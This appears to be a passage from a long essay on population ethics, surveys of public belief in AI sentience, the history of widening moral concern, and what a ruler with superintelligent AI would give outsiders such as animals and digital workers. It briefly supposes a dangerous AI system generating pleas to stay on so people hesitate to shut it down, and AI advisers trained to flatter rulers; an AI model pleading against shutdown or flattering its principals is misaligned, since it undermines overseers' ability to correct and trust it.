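Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, tested this assumption. They asked 157 Americans to imagine a world of a million people who were neither happy nor unhappy, and to rate how one additional person would change it. A rating of 1 meant much worse, 4 equally good and 7 much better:

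| Person added | Average rating | Difference from 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | 5.06 | +1.06 |
| Neither happy nor unhappy | 4.23 | +0.23 |
| Extremely unhappy | 3.08 | −0.92 |

On average, participants thought adding a happy person improved the world about as much as adding an unhappy person worsened it. This contradicts both neutrality and the asymmetry. But these ratings don't measure what anyone would sacrifice to bring a happy person into existence.

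On other questions, people do give suffering more weight than happiness. Caviola and colleagues asked what share of the people in a world would have to be happy for its existence to be better than nothing. If a share *h* is just enough, suffering counts *k* = *h*/(1 − *h*) times as much as happiness. When happiness felt like falling in love and suffering like torture, the average answer was 76%, so *k* was about 3. When both were mild and equally intense, the average was 62%, so *k* was about 1.6. The second figure is the better guide, because torture may be more intense than love. The most common answer in that version was 51%, which gives suffering almost no extra weight.

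People seem far more cautious about creating a world than about judging one. In a pilot study for the same paper, 172 people considered a button that would create a world with 10 people who generally suffer. The median respondent would press it only if the world also had at least 1,000 generally happy people. Someone can think a happy life is good and still not want to be responsible for the suffering that might come with it.

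These intuitions also conflict with each other. Participants preferred to add suffering people to a miserable world if the newcomers suffered less than the rest, because this raised average happiness. When the researchers prompted participants to reflect, they gave more weight to total happiness and suffering.

### Would extinction be uniquely bad?

Human extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations from existing. The philosopher Derek Parfit separated these two losses by comparing peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because humanity could recover from the smaller war and might continue for millions of years.

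In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put similar comparisons to members of the public. Almost 80% of 183 Americans said extinction would be bad, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. But among Britons who considered the basic comparison, only about a quarter agreed with Parfit that extinction was uniquely bad. Most of the rest saw a bigger difference between no catastrophe and near-extinction than between near-extinction and extinction, which suggests that they were thinking of the victims.

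When the researchers added that survivors would build a utopia, about three quarters of participants considered extinction uniquely bad. People can apparently value the existence of future generations, but they either seldom think of it unprompted or don't expect the future to be very good.

### Do people think AI can feel?

A system is sentient if it can have good or bad experiences, such as pleasure or pain. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked about a slightly broader idea. By their definition, a system has subjective experience if it perceives or feels things from its own point of view, even if none of them are pleasant or painful. In May 2024 they surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers. These are the median probabilities that an AI system with subjective experience would exist:

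| | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Already in 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| By 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| By 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| Never | 25% | 10% |

Only about 6% of the invited researchers took part. The invitation mentioned AI but not subjective experience, so the survey probably didn't attract researchers with a special interest in that subject. A 2025 survey by Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad of 67 specialists, including people who study digital minds, found a similar median forecast for 2100, at 65%.

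The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to animals and AI, asks more directly in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey whether sentient robots or AIs already exist. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that of 1,099 Americans surveyed in late 2024, 17% said yes, 45% said no and 38% weren't sure. The share saying yes had been 18% in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, so it did not rise even though chatbots became far more fluent.

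Pauketat and colleagues put the same questions to 1,510 people on Prolific, the recruitment website that Dreksler and colleagues used for their public sample. Prolific participants were less likely to believe that sentient AI already exists (11%) and showed less moral concern for AI, even after adjusting for demographic differences. Dreksler and colleagues' survey may therefore understate the general public's sympathy for AI. Both surveys are from 2024, and opinion may have changed as more people have used newer systems.

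### What would a sentient AI deserve?

Dreksler and colleagues asked whether society should protect the welfare of various groups for their own sake. The table shows the share who agreed:

| Group | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96% | 98% |
| Animals | 91% | 91% |
| The environment | 91% | 90% |
| Businesses and organizations | 49% | 47% |
| AI with subjective experience | 43% | 46% |
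| AI without subjective experience | 22% | 12% |

Survey respondents can say they support protecting a group without giving anything up. Most Americans eat meat, yet 91% of the public wanted to protect animals for their own sake. The 43% support for protecting AI with subjective experience is therefore low.

Respondents also said how an AI system should be treated if they were confident it had subjective experience. About 48% of the public agreed that it should have legal protection from harm, and 33% that it should be free from others' control. More people favored giving it duties, with 77% wanting it to be accountable for its actions and 85% thinking it would have a responsibility to treat all other beings well.

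In the AIMS survey, 66% of those with an opinion supported a ban on developing sentient AI. Supporters may want to prevent machines from suffering, but they may also want to protect people. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 59% of the public thought AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) found that moral concern for AI and support for such bans both rose between 2021 and 2023, so people can become more sympathetic and more fearful at the same time.

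### Why artificial minds are a hard case

If a program can suffer, a company with enough computers could create a million sufferers in an afternoon by copying it. But people's sympathy doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims. In a 1992 study cited by Caviola and colleagues, people were willing to pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000.

Artificial minds would also be useful to own. Meat eaters tend to play down the minds of the animals they eat. The owner of a million digital workers would have a much stronger motive to believe that those workers feel nothing, and a ruler whose power depended on them might too.

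AI systems have no face or body that shows distress unless a designer gives them one, so people may judge them by how human their work seems. Among the public, 68% thought an AI would need subjective experience to match a skilled human therapist, but only 20% thought an AI would need it to accumulate vast wealth. A friendly chatbot is likely to get more sympathy than a system that trades shares, regardless of which one can feel.

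What an AI writes about itself is poor evidence of whether it has feelings. A system trained on human writing can describe pain convincingly whether or not it feels any, and its developer can train it to claim feelings or deny them. Yet 48% of the public and 34% of the researchers considered the AI's own opinion very or extremely important in deciding whether it has subjective experience. Cows can't describe their pain, but their nervous systems resemble ours and share an evolutionary origin with ours, which is much stronger evidence.

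### Including too few or too many

If AI systems can suffer and people treat them as tools, the harm could be enormous. But people can also care about a system that feels nothing. In 2022 a Google engineer claimed that one of the company's language models had developed subjective experience. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous" in 2025.

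Mistaken concern for AI systems is already a practical risk because many people use chatbots for company. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet interact socially with systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. If a lonely man believes his chatbot would suffer without him, its maker could use that belief to keep him paying. People might also hesitate to shut down a dangerous system because it generated pleas to stay on.

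The median member of the public wanted to be 67% confident that an AI had subjective experience before giving it any moral consideration. Taken literally, this rule would allow someone to ignore a system that had a 60% chance of being able to suffer. An alternative is to multiply the benefit of a precaution by the probability that the system can feel. The precaution is then worthwhile when *p* × *w* × *B* is larger than *C*, where *p* is that probability, *B* is the benefit to the system if it can feel, *w* is the weight that benefit deserves, and *C* is the cost of the precaution.

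With a *p* of 5% and full weight, the benefit would have to be more than 20 times the sacrifice. Letting a chatbot end an abusive conversation might pass this test because it requires almost no sacrifice. Giving each copy of a chatbot a vote would be far riskier, since anyone with enough computers could quickly create a million voters.

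## Does moral concern widen over time or with reflection?

Moral concern has widened in some ways over the past three centuries. Governments that once protected the slave trade now ban slavery, and many countries have laws against cruelty to animals. Peter Singer and others believe that reasoning drove much of this change. If so, people who reflected long enough might come to care about beings they now ignore.

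### Singer's escalator

Singer's argument in *The Expanding Circle* starts with how people justify their claims to others in their group. Suppose a fisherman wants a bigger share of his village's catch. He can't persuade the others by saying that he would benefit, because each of them could say the same. He has to give a reason they could accept, such as having done more of the rowing, and he must then accept that reason when somebody else has rowed more.

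People who get used to defending their conduct in this way can apply the same test to the group itself. "They are only from the next village" then begins to look like the same kind of reason as "the share would be mine". Singer thinks the same is true of "they are only animals". He compares reasoning to an escalator because people who step onto it may go farther than they intended.

Singer's test doesn't clearly rule out favoritism. A mother who puts her own child first can accept that every other mother may do the same, so she claims nothing for herself that she denies to others. It is harder to see how this kind of reason could justify giving other people's children no weight at all.

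The argument also seems to depend on somebody demanding a justification. The other fishermen can refuse to row with a man who takes too much, but pigs and people not yet born can't refuse anything, and enslaved people could refuse only at great risk. A ruler who needed nobody's cooperation would never have to start justifying his conduct unless he demanded reasons of himself.

### The case from history

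Lecky, whom Singer quotes at the start of the book, admitted that moral standards differ greatly between ages, but thought that in all of them moral concern tends to widen from the family outward. The psychologist Steven Pinker collected much of the modern evidence for such a trend in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and ended slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, and Brazil became the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery in 1888. The first Geneva Convention, in 1864, required armies to care for wounded enemies. The British Parliament passed a law against the cruel treatment of cattle in 1822.

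Pinker credits reasoning, but also strong governments, trade (which makes foreigners worth more alive than dead) and the spread of reading, which helped people imagine other lives. Because these changes overlapped, history can't show how much reasoning would have done alone.

Some historians think concern widened when exclusion stopped being profitable. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against slavery as its sugar colonies declined. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the slave trade was still profitable when Parliament banned it. In 1999, Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that Britain's campaign against the trade cost it nearly 2% of national income a year for sixty years. If they are even roughly right, self-interest can't be the whole explanation. But when Parliament ended slavery, it compensated only the slave owners, paying them £20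 million.

### Those who lost their place

*The Narrowing Circle*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that the usual history of widening moral concern leaves out those who have lost moral standing, such as gods and the dead. Herodotus tells of a messenger who heard the god Pan complain of neglect, and says the messenger's city made amends. Greek and Roman families kept land partly because their ancestors were buried in it. In 1379 the bishop William of Wykeham founded New College, Oxford, largely so that people there would pray for his soul, and he provided for ten chaplains. According to Richard Dawkins, a fellow of the college, it now has one chaplain and prays for Wykeham twice a year.

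An obvious reply is that people stopped honoring gods because they stopped believing in them. C. S. Lewis similarly argued that people who no longer execute witches because they don't think any exist have not become kinder. Gwern objects that believers in moral progress then count every widening as a moral improvement and dismiss every narrowing as a corrected mistake, so no evidence could count against their view. This is a good objection to the claim that the circle simply grows, but a weaker one to the narrower claim that concern has spread among beings that can suffer. Wykeham is a harder case than Pan because he certainly existed and the college took his money. Whether the college has wronged him depends on whether the dead still have interests.

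People can also be wrong when they decide that a being cannot feel. Someone who concludes that fish feel nothing can stop caring about them without feeling any less kind, and people tend to reach such conclusions about animals they eat.

Some apparent progress may also be temporary. European states gave up judicial torture, took it up again when they revived Roman law, and later abandoned it once more. Gwern suspects that some modern leniency comes from greater safety rather than better morals. The United States has not executed anyone for treason in decades, but it now has little to fear from traitors, whereas in 1780 Benedict Arnold could have opened New York to the British by handing over a single fort.

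Genocide is a much worse reversal, and it can't be explained by people ceasing to believe that the victims exist. Germany had excellent universities, and Jews throughout the country had legal equality from 1871. The Nazi government took away their citizenship in 1935, and by 1945 Germany and its collaborators had murdered about six million European Jews. In 1933 the same government had passed a law to protect animals for their own sake. So moral concern for some beings can grow while concern for others collapses.

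### What pulls concern inward?

Graham and colleagues doubt that reasoning pushes concern only outward. They read Singer as treating attachment to one's own as instinct and wider concern as the result of reason overcoming that instinct. They argue that attachment and wider concern each have roots in both instinct and reason. Some people, for example, defend loyalty on rational grounds, arguing that help for distant people is often inefficient.

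Concern for people outside the ingroup appears before children can argue for it. Babies of five or six months prefer to look at people who have just spoken the babies' native language in a familiar accent, and three-year-olds give more to siblings and friends than to strangers. But one-year-olds also help strangers for no reward, and three-year-olds react badly to unequal shares. Helping a stranger in the same room is very different from caring about a foreigner or an animal, but young children seem to have a basis for both favoritism and wider concern.

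Psychologists disagree about whether close attachments limit wider concern. Paul Bloom argues that empathy makes our own dead children matter far more to us than the enemy's, and so contributes to wars. Jamil Zaki replies that empathy is not a fixed supply and that people can learn to direct it at distant others. Graham and colleagues consider this an open empirical question.

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that evolution gave people a moral capacity that develops differently in different conditions, rather than a fixed tribal morality. This is somewhat like the way some water fleas grow protective spines only when they detect predators. Where outsiders seem to bring violence, disease or competition for food, people keep their moral concern narrow. Where life is safe and institutions work, they can extend it to more beings,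 and arguments like Singer's then have a chance of persuading them.

This account explains reversals better than the image of an escalator does, and it also explains how leaders can cause them. People respond to threats they believe in, even if the threats aren't real. Nazi propaganda described Jews as parasites, and Rwandan broadcasters called Tutsi cockroaches and said they were planning to enslave the Hutu, so many killers could think of murder as self-defense.

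The evidence that security widens concern is weaker. Studies of different countries disagree, and disease doesn't seem to explain why some countries show more favoritism than others. Security is also clearly not enough by itself, since factory farming developed in some of the safest and richest societies in history, where people did not feel threatened by the animals they farmed. Buchanan and Powell can answer that safety only makes wider concern possible. But then knowing that a ruler felt safe would not tell us whether his concern would widen.

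### Meeting outsiders

If people exclude outsiders partly because they fear or know little about them, meeting them should help. *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) combined 515 studies of about 250,000 people in 38 countries. People who had more contact with another group tended to be less prejudiced against it, with an average correlation of −0.21. If both measures follow bell curves, the person with more contact would be the less prejudiced one in about 57 of 100 randomly chosen pairs.

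Pettigrew and Tropp tested whether their result arose because tolerant people seek out more contact, and concluded that it didn't. The experiments among their studies showed a stronger correlation between contact and prejudice, at −0.33. They also found that people usually became less prejudiced against the whole group, not just the members they had met.

A stricter review by Elizabeth Levy Paluck and colleagues (2019) included only the 27 experiments they found that assigned contact at random and measured its effects after a delay. Lowe (2024) notes in *Has intergroup contact delivered* that the average effect was almost identical to the one in the earlier meta-analysis. But contact reduced racial and ethnic prejudice much less than other kinds of prejudice. None of the experiments tested its effect on racial or ethnic prejudice in people over 25, an age group that includes nearly everyone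 likely to hold great power.

In a field experiment by Salma Mousa (2020), contact with Muslims had limited effects on Iraqi Christians whom the Islamic State had driven from their homes. She placed them on soccer teams that were either all Christian or partly Muslim. Those with Muslim teammates were more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to receive a sportsmanship prize, and to train with Muslims six months later. They were not clearly more willing to visit a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul.

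Less prejudice is also not quite the same as more moral concern, since a person can lose a false belief about a group without becoming willing to give anything up for its members. Contact also can't help beings that nobody meets, such as people who will live in 300 years.

### An hour on the ethics of meat

Some evidence on reflection comes from *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020), which tested whether studying the ethics of eating meat in a philosophy class changes what students buy. Cokelet and Singer expected students to buy less meat afterward, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change.

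The experiment involved 1,332 students in four classes at the University of California, Riverside. About half read an article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They discussed it for 50 minutes and could also watch a short film with scenes from factory farms. The others studied the ethics of giving to charity. The researchers later obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students, who didn't know anyone was studying their purchases.

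Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2021), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, repeated the test with new classes in 2019. This time every class discussed meat, but only half of the discussion groups saw the film. The researchers had receipts for 113 of these students and compared them with 226 students who were not taking the classes. The table shows the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat:

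| Students | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, discussed charity | 52% | 52% |
| 2017, discussed meat, film optional | 52% | 45% |
| 2019, not in the classes | 52% | 53% |
| 2019, discussed meat without the film | 50% | 47% |
| 2019, discussed meat and saw the film | 51% | 37% |

In 2017, the drop came from many students eating slightly less meat, and only one appeared to become a vegetarian. Opinions changed more than purchases. Of the students who had studied meat, 43% agreed that eating factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. But students' opinions only weakly predicted what they bought (a correlation of −0.13).

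The 2017 result warrants caution. All the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians, and the researchers couldn't assign students to groups entirely at random. A second test, in which the researchers gave students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, found no effect. Among the 373 students who used them, only about 10% of each group chose a meal without meat.

Most of the teaching assistants in 2019 were not vegetarians, which makes it less likely that students were just copying their teachers. The film made no difference to opinions. The share who considered factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 35% to 51% among students who saw it and from 37% to 56% among those who didn't. But meat purchases fell much more among students who saw the film. With fewer than 60 students in each group, the difference in purchases could be partly due to chance, but it suggests that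 an argument can change what people think without much changing what they buy.

The effect in 2017 lasted at least several weeks. Andrew Jalil and colleagues gave economics students a lesson on how meat affects the climate and health. Meat fell from about 58% of their purchases to 54% but, according to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, gradually rose again within the year. In 2023, however, Jalil and colleagues reported that such a lesson had reduced meat purchases for three years. Few other trials have used real records of what people ate. *Changing Hearts and Plates*, a study of animal-advocacy pamphlets based on more than 200,000 food purchases, mentions only three earlier trials that did.

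Arguments can also have the opposite effect. The students in the 2017 charity group read an article in which Singer argues that people should give to the poor instead of buying luxuries. They were then less inclined to give up expensive luxuries than the students who had studied the ethics of eating meat. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that the students may have resented the challenge, or understood better how much they would have to give up.

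### A long time to think

No study has observed a person who reflects for many years with good information and no outside pressure. Professional ethicists may come closest. In a survey by Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, about 60% of ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals is morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But the ethicists reported eating meat about as often as other professors. Schwitzgebel and Rust also found them no better at giving to charity, donating blood or keeping in touch with their mothers. German ethicists in the 1930s were no less likely than other professors to join the Nazi party.

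This doesn't prove that reflection has no effect on behavior. Ethicists might have behaved worse without it, or they may eat meat because their colleagues do. It also doesn't prove that reflection widened the moral concern they express, since people who already worry about animals may be more likely to study ethics.

Accurate information should widen moral concern most where people exclude others because of a factual mistake. If a man ignores fish only because he thinks they can't feel pain, evidence of their pain gives him a reason to change, but it gives no such reason to a man who already knows they feel pain and doesn't mind.

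Becoming more consistent doesn't guarantee wider concern either. Someone who loves dogs and eats pigs may notice that he has no good reason for treating them so differently. He can become consistent by caring more about pigs or less about dogs. Which he chooses probably depends on what he cared about to begin with and how much he wants to keep eating pork. Teachers also assigned the students in these experiments an article on one side of the question, whereas a person reflecting alone can avoid the arguments he dislikes.

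Freedom from outside pressure would protect a person from propaganda and from conforming to cruel customs, but it would also remove some of what widened moral concern in the past. British slave owners faced slave revolts, sugar boycotts and petitions with hundreds of thousands of signatures; they didn't come to abolition through private reasoning.

Individual slave owners sometimes had years to think and little pressure to act. Thomas Jefferson condemned slavery for most of his adult life, but he owned more than 600 people over the years and freed fewer than ten. Robert Carter III, another rich Virginian of the same generation, began freeing more than 450 people in 1791, after a religious conversion and against the wishes of many of his neighbors. Virginia law allowed both men to free the people they owned, and both knew well what slavery was like.

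## Would a ruler with ordinary human values provide for beings outside the circle?

Thomas Jefferson could not have freed the people he owned without giving up the way he lived. He was so deep in debt that after his death his heirs sold 130 of them. A ruler whose AI did all the work, however, would need nobody's labor and could be generous just by instructing the AI. Suppose such a ruler has average human values. He loves his family and friends, cares a little about strangers and has hardly thought about chickens or computer programs.

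### Why abundance might be enough

In a 2026 online debate about AI that obeys one or a few people, the optimist argued that most such rulers would do a great deal of good, because most people wish others more good than harm and rulers have usually oppressed people for gain. Russian landowners exploited their serfs for money, and Leopold II of Belgium terrorized the Congolese for rubber. In the optimist's view, a ruler with superintelligent AI would gain nothing from oppression and could make everyone rich without noticing the expense. The optimist put the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99%, with most of the remaining risk coming from rulers who enjoy cruelty.

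Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* gives a joking version of the argument. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth. If people like him ended up owning the universe, the worst fate for everyone else would be "owning a terraformed moon in one of his galaxies".

The pessimist in the debate pointed out that the early United States had little use for Native Americans' labor and took their land anyway. He also thought that if people were as good as the optimist believed, rich countries would not have so much easily preventable homelessness.

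How much very rich people give away now is some guide to what such a ruler would do. Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI could affect the long-term future, estimates in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a 5% return, they could spend $800 billion a year without getting poorer. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that amount. An optimist can reply that 6% of an economy run by superintelligent machines would be an enormous sum.

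### One percent of everything

Suppose the ruler values a benefit to outsiders at *w* = 0.01 times the same benefit to himself and his circle. How much he gives outsiders also depends on how quickly extra wealth becomes less valuable to each side. If each side's benefit grows with the logarithm of its wealth, outsiders get a share of *w*/(1 + *w*), or about 1% of everything. The same formula applies to people dividing $1,000 in the 60-country survey.

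A 1% share of the world economy could be plenty or very little, depending on how much the economy grows. It now produces about $14,000 a year per person. If AI made it a thousand times larger, 1% would come to about $140,000 a year for each person alive today. If it grew only tenfold, 1% would be $1,400 a year each, and people who could no longer earn anything because machines did all the work might have little else.

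If an extra dollar is always worth the same to both sides, the ruler keeps every dollar, however many he has. The two sides' benefits can also have different shapes. This table shows what outsiders get if the ruler has 1,000,000 units to divide and the benefit to each side of receiving *x* units is either ln(*x*) or simply *x*:

| Benefit to the ruler's circle | Benefit to outsiders | Outsiders get if *w* = 0.01 | Outsiders get if *w* = 0 |
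|---|---|---|---|
| ln(*x*) | ln(*x*) | 9,901 | 0 |
| *x* | *x* | 0 | 0 |
| ln(*x*) | *x* | 999,900 | 0 |
| *x* | ln(*x*) | 0.01 | 0 |

Optimists seem to have something like the third row in mind. A ruler can consume only so much, and once he has what he wants, even faint goodwill is enough for him to give the rest to others. Forethought accepts that selfish wants usually run out sooner than altruistic ones, but lists some selfish wants that might never run out. Someone could want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or want ever more copies of himself, or collect galaxies for the sake of owning them. If the ruler has even one want like this, he may eventually spend nearly all his wealth on it.

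Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a dictator with $100 trillion to spend on ordinary comforts, simulated copies of himself, and a good that everyone values, such as new civilizations full of happy people. Each additional comfort matters less to him the more he has, while additional copies and additional units of the shared good don't lose value. He values the copies 5 billion times as much as the shared good, so he spends $400 on comforts and the rest on copies.

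The billionaires fit the first row best, since they are extremely rich and still give away only a modest share. A share of 6% implies a *w* of about 0.07. Their concern for strangers is probably lower, because some of the money goes to universities and opera houses that they and their friends use. Forethought also notes that people rarely give a much larger share of their income after learning that a charity does far more good than they thought. People would behave this way if they set aside a fixed share for others, as the ruler in the first row does.

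But the first row treats all outsiders as if they were one person. Suppose the ruler instead gives each of the 1,000 people in his circle a weight of 1 and each of 8 billion outsiders a weight of 0.01. The outsiders' total weight is then 80 million and the circle's is 1,000, so outsiders get 99.999% of the wealth, although each insider still gets 100 times as much as each outsider. A ruler who counted people this way would be good for nearly everyone, but few people do, judging by those who would pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as 200,000.

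Many rulers could provide more for outsiders than one would, even if none of them were kinder. Suppose many equally rich people all value a dollar spent on ending poverty at a hundredth of a dollar spent on their own pleasures, however much they have already spent on either. None of them would pay to end poverty alone. But if they agree to tax themselves, each dollar that one of them pays comes with a dollar from everyone else, so the tax is worth paying if there are more than 100 of them. Forethought therefore favors spreading power widely under a government that can collect taxes, though the tax would change nothing for people who always give a fixed share.

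*The Value of Moral Diversity* estimates that the best number of powerholders for reaching a nearly ideal future is between about 10,000 and 1 million, if they differ as much as randomly chosen people do. The true figure is probably higher, since the models leave out a lot. A single ruler has nobody to bargain with. But even a million powerholders would tend to put resources toward what they all valued, which might be happy human societies rather than the welfare of very different minds.

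### Harm as a side effect

Outsiders who get no gift from the ruler are no worse off than before, but he may also harm them while getting something he wants. Let *H* be the harm to them and *C* what he would lose by stopping. If he weighs the two, giving their harm a weight *w* relative to his own loss, he stops when *w* × *H* is greater than *C*.

Suppose one of his factories poisons a river and does 50 units of harm to people downstream. At a weight of 0.01, their harm counts as 0.5 units to him. He won't clean up the river if doing so leaves him 1 unit worse off, but he will if his AI invents a filter that leaves him only 0.3 units worse off. If the people downstream have a weight of zero, he won't accept even the smallest loss to install a filter. He might still switch to a cleaner process because it made better products, in which case the people downstream would benefit by chance.

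Most people also accept a rule against hurting others, which might stop the ruler from poisoning the river. They apply it much less often to animals, and it is unclear whether they would apply it to software.

Foreigners would probably do better than any other outsiders. The way people split money in the 60-country survey implied that they gave a foreigner about 0.6 times the weight of a compatriot. The ruler's figure would be lower, because he would be comparing foreigners with himself and his friends. AI could also supply substitutes for most of what rulers have taken from foreigners, such as labor and rubber.

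It could not replace a holy city or a particular stretch of coast, and it could not easily replace real obedience, if that is what the ruler wants. The pessimist in the debate worried about a ruler who sincerely wants to do good and forces gay people into conversion therapy. Such a ruler might make foreigners rich but forbid them to practice their religion, and see both as kindness.

Personal enemies are in more danger, because the ruler may want them to be worse off. Abundance also makes cruelty cheap, so a ruler who would never spend a tenth of his income on revenge might spend a billionth of it.

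### Animals on farms and in the wild

Cheap substitutes could help farmed animals a great deal. Suppose a factory-farmed chicken suffers so much in its six weeks of life that a person would pay $500 to avoid the same suffering. If the ruler gave the chicken's suffering 0.01 times the weight of a person's, he would pay up to $5 extra per bird for meat grown from cells. At a weight of 0.001 he would pay up to 50 cents extra, and at zero he would pay nothing extra. If his AI could make meat that tasted the same for a few cents more per bird, a ruler who cared only slightly about chickens would close the farms.

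Some people might still insist on meat from a real animal, as some insist on natural diamonds even though laboratories can grow identical ones. That wish would then be part of *C*, and no invention could remove it. The stakes are high because farms hold so many animals. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) suggest that the suffering on farms may cancel out most or all of the gains in human welfare so far.

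Wild animals are a different case, because most of their suffering comes from hunger, parasites and predators, not from anything the ruler does. To help them, he would have to decide to interfere with nature, which many people would regard as spoiling it. A ruler who loves wilderness would therefore have to give up some of it to help the animals.

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which the Earth is an untouched natural paradise and animals hardly suffer. It would be difficult to have both. A cod can lay millions of eggs, but in a stable population only about two of each pair's young survive to breed. Nobody knows whether a newly hatched cod can suffer, but many mammals and birds also die young. A ruler who loved nature but didn't consider how wild animals fare might introduce wildlife to other planets and multiply whatever suffering it involves.

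### Digital workers

Digital workers are AI systems that do the jobs people do now. If they can suffer, they may be the beings most at risk under a ruler with ordinary human values. He could lose his entire economy and perhaps his power by freeing them, whereas freeing farm animals would mean giving up a kind of food.

Treating digital workers well might be much cheaper than freeing them. Suppose that making a worker's life pleasant takes 1% more computing power. A ruler who cared even slightly about the worker's welfare would probably pay for that, as he would pay more for chicken from better-treated birds. He might also find a design that worked just as well but felt nothing. A ruler who didn't care at all would have no reason to look for one.

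Forethought thinks trade could solve the problem if power were shared. When most people don't care about digital minds but could improve their lives with little sacrifice, the few who do care can offer them something in return. A single ruler could take whatever those few had to offer, so he would have no need to trade. Digital workers might not object either, since designers could make them never complain and even enjoy serving.

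People disagree about whether such a mind would have grounds for complaint. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention the view that it is wrong to own a being with moral status, even one that likes its work, and the view that switching one off is a kind of death. They also describe the opposite mistake of giving digital beings the vote. If those beings then multiplied, they would soon outnumber humans and could run society as they liked, which would be a disaster if human values have some special importance. An ordinary ruler is unlikely to make that mistake, because it would mean giving up his own power.

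### People who could be created

A ruler with access to other galaxies could also decide how many people will ever live. The average American in one survey thought that an extra happy person makes the world better. A ruler may agree and still fill a galaxy with monuments, or leave it empty because he doesn't care enough to settle it.

If he does create people, he can choose what they are like. The pessimist in the debate feared that the ruler would replace us with creatures he liked better. A less dramatic version of this could happen in the worked model. If the ruler created a trillion people who adored him and took them into his circle, they would compete with everyone outside it for the same wealth. Under the logarithmic version, in which he counts people one by one, 8 billion outsiders with a weight of 0.01 each would together get 80 million parts out of about a trillion, or 0.008% of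 the wealth.

That is still a lot if the total is large enough. But their share would have fallen from 99.999% even though the ruler cared no less about any of them.

### When the ruler is wrong about who can suffer

A ruler with wide sympathies can still do great harm if he is mistaken about which beings can feel. He stops a harmful practice when *p* × *w* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *p* is again his estimate of the probability that the being can feel. If he is certain that fish feel nothing, *p* is zero, and he treats them as he would if he didn't care about them.

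The optimist expects AI to correct such errors. Dictators have often caused disasters because their officials lied to them. In 1959 the Communist Party chief of the Soviet region of Ryazan promised to triple its meat deliveries and kept his promise by slaughtering even dairy cows and breeding animals, which ruined production for years afterward. An AI adviser would have no career to protect. The optimist also argues that a superintelligent system would flatter the ruler only if he told it to, and that he would remember giving that order.

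He could avoid giving it, though, by never asking the question. A ruler who asks his AI how to get more work out of his digital workers will get a good answer, but it doesn't have to mention whether they suffer. An adviser that raised the subject unprompted might be more useful, but the ruler decides what kind of adviser he has. Forethought compares this to the way politicians choose advisers who broadly share their outlook, then ask them how to act on it, not whether it is wrong.

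Moorhouse and MacAskill also worry that people would train AI advisers in a way that leads to convenient conclusions, such as that digital beings are mere tools. This is a particular danger because the adviser may itself be a digital being.

Even a perfectly honest adviser might be able to offer only a probability that a digital mind feels anything, because scientists could learn everything about how it works and still disagree. If the adviser put the probability at 20%, a ruler who shared the median American's threshold of 67% would believe the estimate and still do nothing.

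AI advice is therefore likely to help most when the ruler has no stake in an error and there is good evidence against it. For example, an AI could probably convince him that lobsters feel pain, if they do, more easily than that he owns a trillion slaves.

### How much could a good future miss?

Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay is part of *Better Futures*, a series Forethought published in August 2025. *Better Futures* argues that humanity could survive, become rich and live happily, and still miss most of the value the future could have.

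Moorhouse and MacAskill measure the value of futures using gambles. Extinction scores 0, and the best future humanity could reach if things went exceptionally well scores 1. A future scores 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between those two. In their common-sense utopia, 100 billion happy and free people are living at any time. It might score 0.8 on moral views where adding ever more good lives gains little, but 0.0001 on the view that twice as many good lives are twice as good. On that second view, space matters enormously. Humanity could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies, so even a perfect society that stayed in ours would achieve only a 20-billionth of what was possible.

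A future can also fall short because of one serious mistake. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating its value as the product of several scores between 0 and 1, for things such as happiness, freedom and variety. If five scores are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, each averages 0.5 but their product averages about 0.03. A world that scores 0.9 on four of them and 0.1 on the fifth has a value of about 0.07.

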